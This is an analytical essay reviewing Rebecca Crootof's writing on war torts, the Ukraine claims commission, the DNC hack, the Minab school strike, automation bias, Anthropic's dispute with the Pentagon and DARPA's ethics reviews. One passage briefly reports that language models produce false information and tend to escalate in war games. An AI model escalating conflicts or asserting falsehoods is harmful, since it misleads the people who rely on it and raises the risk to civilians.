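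Crootof answers only that she will probably keep arguing for closing such gaps, but in a more nuanced way. She could have given a better answer by using Danaher's own distinction between gaps in blame and gaps in compensation. The relief he describes comes mostly from sparing people blame. Under a war torts scheme, the state could pay victims without any individual taking the blame, so Danaher's argument gives little reason to leave victims uncompensated.

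### The claims commission for Ukraine

Crootof hoped that anger at Russia's invasion would do for war torts what the Nuremberg trials had eventually done for war crimes. But the governments discussing compensation in 2022 were considering a claims commission only for Ukraine. She feared that a "one-off, bespoke institution" would leave victims of less publicised wars with nothing.

The International Claims Commission for Ukraine still covers only one conflict. Governments signed the convention creating it in The Hague on December 16, 2025, almost exactly three years after Crootof's post (Klimka, 2026, *Seimas ratifikavo konvenciją dėl Tarptautinės paraiškų dėl Ukrainos nagrinėjimo komisijos įsteigimo*). Rádio RSI English's *Slovakia Signed Ukraine Claims Convention* describes the commission's task as dealing with claims for damage caused by Russia.

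The commission hasn't started work either. By October 1, 2026, 40 countries and the European Union had signed the convention, but only nine countries and the EU had ratified it, according to ZMINA's *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine ratified by only 10* (2026). The commission needs 25 ratifications and enough money to begin. Later that month, Germany's parliament approved the convention, as Ukrinform reported in *Бундестаг схвалив участь Німеччини в Міжнародній компенсаційній комісії для України*.

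A register of damage is already collecting claims and evidence, and on September 30 it opened the last of its 43 categories, which range from torture and the death of relatives to lost jobs and damaged heritage. The commission will decide how much each claimant should get, and a planned fund will pay. Individuals can file claims themselves, which addresses one of Crootof's complaints about state responsibility. But Ukraine's representative to the Council of Europe told its assembly that people want to know when compensation will come. According to ZMINA, he said trust will not grow until they see "at least a first real payment".

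The commission is also a poor precedent for compensating lawful harm. The invasion was illegal, and the legal scholar Adil Haque has suggested that Russia may therefore owe reparation for all the damage it did directly in combat, including by strikes that complied with international humanitarian law. Abraham thinks this is clear only for occupied territory. Even on Haque's view, Russia would be paying because it started an unlawful war, so his argument would not cover civilians harmed by a state lawfully defending itself.

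In 2022 Crootof mentioned a possible source of the money, the roughly $300 billion in Russian assets that other countries had frozen. In *War Reparations* (2023), Hathaway, Mills and Poston warn that seizing these assets would violate sovereign immunity, which protects one state's property from another state, and so would answer one breach of international law with a second. They argue for countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would be unlawful if they did not respond to an earlier wrong.

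### The hack of the Democratic National Committee

Countermeasures are also central to Crootof's January 2017 post. In July 2016 WikiLeaks published more than 18,000 emails from the Democratic National Committee (DNC), and American intelligence agencies concluded that Russia was behind the hack. On December 29 the Obama administration sanctioned five Russian organisations and four people, expelled 35 suspected intelligence operatives and closed two Russian compounds. Crootof argues that international law may not have allowed the stronger response that critics wanted.

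Military force was not an option. Under the UN Charter, a state may use force on its own initiative only to defend itself against an "armed attack", and the threshold for an armed attack is high. Crootof notes that even Stuxnet, a cyberattack that destroyed thousands of Iranian centrifuges, may not have met it.

Countermeasures were probably unavailable too, because they require an earlier breach of international law. The obvious candidate was the rule against intervening in another state's affairs, but an intervention is unlawful only if it is coercive. Drawing on the legal scholars Sean Watts and Ryan Goodman, Crootof argues that altering votes in a voting machine would be coercive but publishing private emails is not. The hack might still have violated American sovereignty, but the administration never publicly called it a breach of international law, probably because that would have raised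 questions about similar American operations.

That left retorsions, unfriendly but lawful acts such as expelling diplomats, cutting aid or imposing sanctions. Crootof doubts that these would deter future hacks.

Even if the hack was illegal, she argues, the rules on countermeasures work poorly for cyberattacks. The victim must first ask the offender to stop, and may act only to bring it back into compliance, not to punish it. But a cyberattack is often over before the victim notices, and by the time investigators have identified the culprit, there may be nothing left to stop, so any response looks like punishment. Responding quickly is also risky, because hackers can leave a trail that points to an innocent country, and a state that retaliates against the wrong country breaks international law itself.

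Attribution in the DNC case was slow even by these standards. William Banks, in *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* (2017), recounts that the FBI first warned the committee in September 2015. The government did not publicly name Russia until October 2016, and the agencies did not agree until December that Russian military intelligence had directed the emails to WikiLeaks.

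### Law or politics?

Three months before Crootof's post, Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor and former government lawyer, explained American weakness without mentioning legal limits. Goldsmith (2016), in *The DNC Hack and (the Lack of) Deterrence*, describes a pattern of "dithering" that went back to Chinese theft of trade secrets and the hack of Sony. In his account, the United States had the best cyber weapons in the world but depended more than any other country on poorly defended networks, so it had the most to lose if a conflict escalated.

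Banks takes a position between the two. He agrees with Crootof that the government carefully kept its response within the law, but attributes the delay partly to politics. Officials probably feared escalation, needed Russia's cooperation on Syria and expected Hillary Clinton to win anyway. Sanctions before the election would also have looked like help for Clinton.

The political explanation for the mild response seems stronger than the legal one. Goldsmith discusses a proposal by Michael Morell, a former CIA official, for "deep sanctions on the entire Russian economy". Goldsmith doubted that they would work, but Crootof counts unilateral sanctions among the lawful options, so the administration could have gone much further without using force or countermeasures. Crootof says only that law "may" have shaped the response, which is more careful than her title, *The DNC Hack Demonstrates the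 Need for Cyber-Specific Deterrents*. Her argument that countermeasures work badly online is stronger and doesn't depend on this case.

In the post she calls for new rules but does not say what they should be, and refers readers to a forthcoming article, *International Cybertorts*. The article applies much the same idea to cyberspace as *War Torts* applies to armed conflict. A state would be liable for cyber operations that cause significant harm in another country, whether or not they were otherwise unlawful. This would avoid some of the difficulties she describes in the post. The United States could have claimed compensation without declaring that operations like its own were illegal. A slow investigation also matters less for a compensation claim than for a countermeasure, because money can still repair some of the damage years later.

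The idea works better for an attack that disables a hospital's computers than for election interference, because it is hard to say what the leaked emails cost or whom Russia should have paid. Russia would also have had to accept the claim. If Goldsmith is right that fear of escalation held the United States back, cybertorts might still have helped a little, because demanding compensation from Russia is less provocative than hacking it in return.

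## Whether human oversight and careful design can prevent harm

### The strike on the school in Minab

Compensation comes too late for the people a strike has killed. In her April 2026 post, Crootof asks how armed forces could make fewer lethal mistakes. She starts with the American missile strike on Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, southern Iran, which killed about 120 children. The school stood next to a military installation. According to Just Security's *The Dangers of Hegseth's "Warfighter" Ethos* (2026), maps clearly labelled the school and satellite images showed its sports field.

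Shortly before the strike, the AI company Anthropic had quarrelled publicly with the Pentagon, and people speculated that a defence version of its model, Claude, was partly to blame for the strike. Crootof replies that the real problem is the Pentagon's "deeply flawed decision-making process for target selection", whether or not AI was part of it. She thinks bad data probably led to the strike. She also cites two earlier American strikes in Afghanistan, one on a medical facility in 2015 that killed at least 42 people and one in 2021 that killed ten civilians. She argues that in both cases operators took ambiguous information as proof that the target was legitimate.

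Crootof's post is less blunt than its title, *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI*, and acknowledges that AI can cause harm. AI lets each operator attack more targets, so old errors can happen more often, and it adds new ones. Language models generate false information and tend to escalate in war games. Other systems are easy to fool. In a DARPA test, eight Marines got past software trained to recognise Marines, using tactics such as somersaulting or hiding under a cardboard box.

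Crootof's post puts the strike in March, but it happened on February 28, the first day of the war. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) makes a similar mistake in a photo caption dated March 5. Crootof, The Intercept and a July letter on the U.S. Senate (2026) website all give a death toll of at least 175, while O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) gives 156.

The death count doesn't affect her argument, but the date supports it slightly. According to a second letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, on the U.S. Senate website, the Pentagon's opening strikes used target lists prepared in advance, and the school was on them. An analyst had reportedly questioned the record as early as 2019, years before Claude existed.

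### Why a human in the loop is not enough

Crootof writes that having a person approve every target "is not a solution", partly because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's conclusion even when other evidence contradicts it. She considers this bias a primary cause of the 1988 *Vincennes* disaster, in which the crew trusted the Aegis system's fighter icon over hard data, such as the fact that a fighter is half the size of a passenger plane.

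People can also misunderstand a machine without trusting it too much. Crootof blames a confusing navigation interface for the 2017 accident that killed ten sailors on the warship *John S. McCain*.

The *Vincennes* is a less clear example than Crootof suggests. O'Connor notes that later investigations blamed errors by an overwhelmed crew within range of enemy aircraft. Crew error and trust in the icon may both have played a part, since people under pressure have less time to question what an icon shows. But a crew that expected an attack might have made the same mistake without the icon.

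On the Lawfare podcast in July 2024, Crootof said that *Humans in the Loop*, her paper with Nicholson Price and Margot Kaminski, heavily criticised the "slap a human on it" approach. Many studies show that people defer to computers, she said, and some drivers have followed their navigation systems into the ocean. She said that, depending on the system, designers may need to change the AI or the way it presents data.

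Crootof's example was a DARPA programme called Friction for Accountability in Conversational Transactions (FACT), which looks for "useful speed bumps" in conversations with language models. People examine a spoken answer less critically than a page of search results, so the software should sometimes slow them down. But if it annoys them too much, they will switch to a system without speed bumps. The programme had not yet found a way to slow people down without driving them away. In the April 2026 post, Crootof says much less about remedies and recommends only in general terms smart system design and learning from high-risk industries.

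Military software has been moving towards less friction. The Pentagon uses Palantir's Maven Smart System for intelligence and targeting. Rozouvan (2026), in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting*, reports that parts of Palantir's platform can be automated to the point where an operator only approves a target and the software connects sensor to weapon. In trials, a soldier approved targets on a phone or tablet. Because a person still approves each target, this is not an autonomous weapon system by Crootof's definition or the Pentagon's. A treaty limited to autonomous weapons would therefore probably not cover it.

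The number of targets also limits what a human in the loop can do. O'Connor reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. Even with many people sharing that work, each has little time per target. Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London, quoted by MyJoyOnline, warns that the emphasis on speed and scale leaves "very little time for meaningful verification".

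### Evidence that came out after the post

The reporting so far mostly supports Crootof on where the error came from. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to be the cause and that ordinary human error was more likely. They said Claude did not create targets directly but worked with Maven to identify points of interest. Their department was promoting AI, so they had some reason to say this, but later reports also pointed to old data.

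In July, three sources told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), the Pentagon's target-development platform contained the alerts. If so, the software flagged the problem and people overrode it. This is better evidence for Crootof's title than any she had in April. However, it is nearly the opposite of automation bias, because on this point people deferred to the software too little.

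In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, international law scholars Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) make the best argument for also blaming AI. They accept that AI may not have created the faulty intelligence. They cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who said that the agency's rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but that many records went years without review and the agency's leaders tolerated this. An outdated record can sit harmlessly in a database for years, but it becomes dangerous when software helps planners turn thousands of records into strikes within days, with less time to check each one.

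O'Connor similarly says that press reports blamed a combination of outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. He also reports that former officials think AI-supported systems largely did what they were programmed to do, while the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Their view is compatible with both accounts, since neither depends on a software malfunction.

This disagreement is partly about words. The Pentagon chose both the software and the pace, so Crootof can count over-reliance on AI as a flaw in the Pentagon's process. But it is also about how much design can achieve. Crootof thinks good design can mitigate most of the problems with AI in complex decisions. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that these systems remove the pauses in which people doubt and verify, and that armed forces want them largely because they are fast. They seem right that a safe process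 would have to be slower. Crootof writes that better design can also make armed forces more effective, but a commander who measures success by the number of targets hit may disagree.

The July reports also complicate her legal argument. Crootof presents the strike as the kind of accident for which existing law gives no remedy, but international humanitarian law excuses only reasonable mistakes. Woodcock and Dorsey say that relying on information known to be outdated is arguably reckless and "not a genuine accident". If they are right, the United States may owe Iran reparation under the ordinary rules of state responsibility, though the families would still have no claim of their own.

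The Pentagon's investigation may show how much AI contributed. According to lawmakers cited by Egypt Independent (2026), the investigating officer submitted a first version in April, and Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, has held on to it since. The Pentagon had not released the findings as of late November.

### The abolished civilian-harm programme

Crootof has good evidence that the Pentagon knew how to do better. In August 2022, the Pentagon published a plan for reducing civilian harm, which included using AI tools to lower the risk. It then adopted a formal policy, hired about 166 people and set up offices to do this. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents had found that misidentification caused half of civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan, and that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. Under Hegseth,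 the Pentagon scrapped the policies, eliminated the jobs and closed the offices.

Crootof credits this work to the Biden administration, but Just Security traces it to a review that James Mattis, defence secretary in Trump's first term, ordered in 2017. The work had therefore already continued through one change of president.

Crootof writes of the closures that "the dead schoolgirls paid the price", which goes further than the evidence. If an analyst doubted the record in 2019, it stayed wrong throughout the years the programme ran. The staff might still have caught the error while planners prepared for the war, but nobody has shown that they would have.

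Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the Pentagon on civilian harm, makes a more modest case for such work. He told O'Connor that the greatest risk is that nobody checks the results, whether a human or a machine made the decision. Without that check, an armed force can't tell whether its AI tools are making things better or worse. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, "so they don't get them".

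### What Anthropic's refusal shows

According to Crootof, Anthropic told the Pentagon that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapon systems, and the Pentagon punished the company by labelling Claude a supply-chain risk. She argues that military contractors normally have every reason to exaggerate what their products can do, especially since they are protected from liability for defects. If one of them publicly admits that its technology is unreliable, she concludes, it is fair to assume that generative AI is "far too unreliable" for autonomous weapons.

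The admission is some evidence, but Crootof makes too much of it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the Pentagon had refused two safeguards, one ruling out the use of the company's models for fully autonomous weapons and the other for domestic mass surveillance (Fortune, 2026). Concern about reliability can hardly explain the second, because a more reliable model would make surveillance more effective. Anthropic was therefore also objecting to what the government might do with its product, although Crootof writes that this was not a case of civilians "trying to tell the military what to do". A company that sells itself as careful may also gain customers by refusing such uses, so the admission was not purely against its interest.

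The Pentagon's refusal doesn't show that it considered Claude reliable enough either. According to Fortune, the dispute was about whether Anthropic could put usage limits in its contracts. An official might agree that the model wasn't ready for autonomous weapons and still insist that the military make that decision. Hegseth's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic sued over, is harder to defend with that argument.

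Amodei's two conditions also had little to do with Minab. They allowed Claude to help analysts find points of interest as long as people made the final decision, which is the kind of human oversight Crootof considers inadequate. Her better point is that nobody should depend on private companies to prevent misuse of military AI. If one contractor refuses a sale, the buyer may find another supplier.

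### Publication norms in 2019

Crootof had considered a different kind of voluntary restraint in her October 2019 post on GPT-2. OpenAI had at first released only a small version of the model, and critics accused the company of exaggerating the danger of fake news and spam to get attention.

Crootof proposed ten factors for researchers to weigh before publishing. Most concern the possible harm: its source, victims, form, size, likelihood, imminence and duration, and whether anyone could limit or reverse it. She also asks researchers to consider whether victims would find out and have any remedy, and what benefits would be lost by not publishing.

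Crootof recognised that a company might use safety as a pretext for commercial secrecy. She said it should still disclose what its system can do and why it is withholding the rest, so that others can criticise weak excuses. She also noted that researchers who hold work back can still publish it later, while publication can't be undone. This favours caution, though too much caution would also block useful work.

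The post dates from a time when AI researchers expected one another to publish and OpenAI had to justify holding back. By 2026 the leading American companies sell access to their strongest models and routinely keep the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private, and they hardly need safety as a pretext. Decisions about who may use a model and for what are now more contested, as in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

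### Asking the questions during development

At DARPA in 2024, Crootof turned a similar list of questions into a procedure. The agency starts about 50 programmes a year, according to DARPA's *Introducing ELSI* (2024). Crootof explained on the Lawfare podcast that each new programme would go through an "ELSI assessment" while its managers were still deciding on its structure, tests and measures of success.

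First, an adviser learns what problem the programme is meant to solve and how. The adviser and the team then look for issues that will arise during the work. A programme on a wearable medical device, for instance, should plan for regulatory approval from the start. Next, they assume the technology succeeds and discuss who would use it, who would be affected, and how adversaries might respond. The adviser ends with recommendations, such as consulting the agency's lawyers, holding a workshop with affected groups, or changing a measure of success. If a technology could benefit many people, the team might make a low price one of its goals.

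Crootof's catchphrase for this is "early and often". She said it would be a failure if staff filled in a worksheet once and considered the matter closed, because a working prototype raises questions that nobody could have asked about the original idea.

Crootof's main evidence that this helps is a story about a programme she advised before joining DARPA. Without telling the advisers, the agency had planned to compare a track that used their recommendations with one that did not. It dropped the comparison because the developers considered the advice good engineering and wanted to adopt it. Crootof said that the developer who took the most advice was the only one to meet all the technical goals, and that the programme stayed on schedule.

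This is one anecdote from a member of the group whose work it praises. Better teams may simply be more willing to accept advice, and DARPA abandoned the comparison that could have tested this. Crootof's accounts may also differ slightly. On the podcast, she said the developers welcomed "every single recommendation". In her 2024 blog post *Front- and Back-End Accountability for Military AI*, she describes what is probably the same programme, Urban Reconnaissance through Supervised Autonomy, and says the developers welcomed "many" of the recommendations.

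The blog post's recommendations were a more transparent system and a less biasing, more intuitive interface. These are sensible protections against automation bias, and engineers had good reason to like them. The story includes little about what happens when the advice would make a weapon slower, less capable or not worth building. Crootof writes that a review might "scuttle a program" but gives no example of one that did.

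Her interviewer, Kevin Frazier, raised this problem using the example of a $78 million DARPA programme for more efficient AI chips. He asked whether a review would consider not starting such work, since rivals might see the work as a move in an AI arms race. Crootof answered that a review should compare the added benefits and risks with what others are already doing, and should also consider the consequences of not going ahead. This is reasonable for a single programme. But if every country reasons that its rivals will build the technology anyway, each project may pass its review while the race continues, and she did not say how a review could avoid this.

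### Whether voluntary review can last

In the blog post, Crootof distinguishes "front-end" moral accountability from "back-end" legal accountability. DARPA's programme managers have great influence over new weapons but no legal liability for how others use them, and she thinks this is right. But she wants them to feel morally responsible for their design choices. Because accidents will still happen, she also wants a legal mechanism to compensate civilians.

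DARPA can design a system that records how its operators make decisions, but it doesn't control how the armed forces later use that system. No review at DARPA would have made anyone update the record of the school in Minab.

The front-end review also depends on the people in charge. DARPA's director supported it and declared 2024 the "Year of ELSI". DARPA staff usually leave after two to four years. Crootof said on the podcast that she hoped to change the agency's culture and was pleased that a successor would bring fresh ideas, but the people she persuaded will soon leave too. Hegseth dismantled the civilian-harm programme even though it had a formal policy and about 166 staff. A review that relies on a visiting scholar and goodwill would be easier to end, although engineers may keep the parts that make their products work better.

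In April 2026 Crootof argued that compensation would create incentives that "careless and cavalier leaders" could not easily undermine. This is plausible once such a scheme exists, but those leaders or their successors would first have to agree to it. Legislation could come sooner, and Just Security urges Congress to write the civilian-harm practices into law and fund them properly. A defence secretary could still neglect offices that Congress had created, but could not legally abolish them alone.
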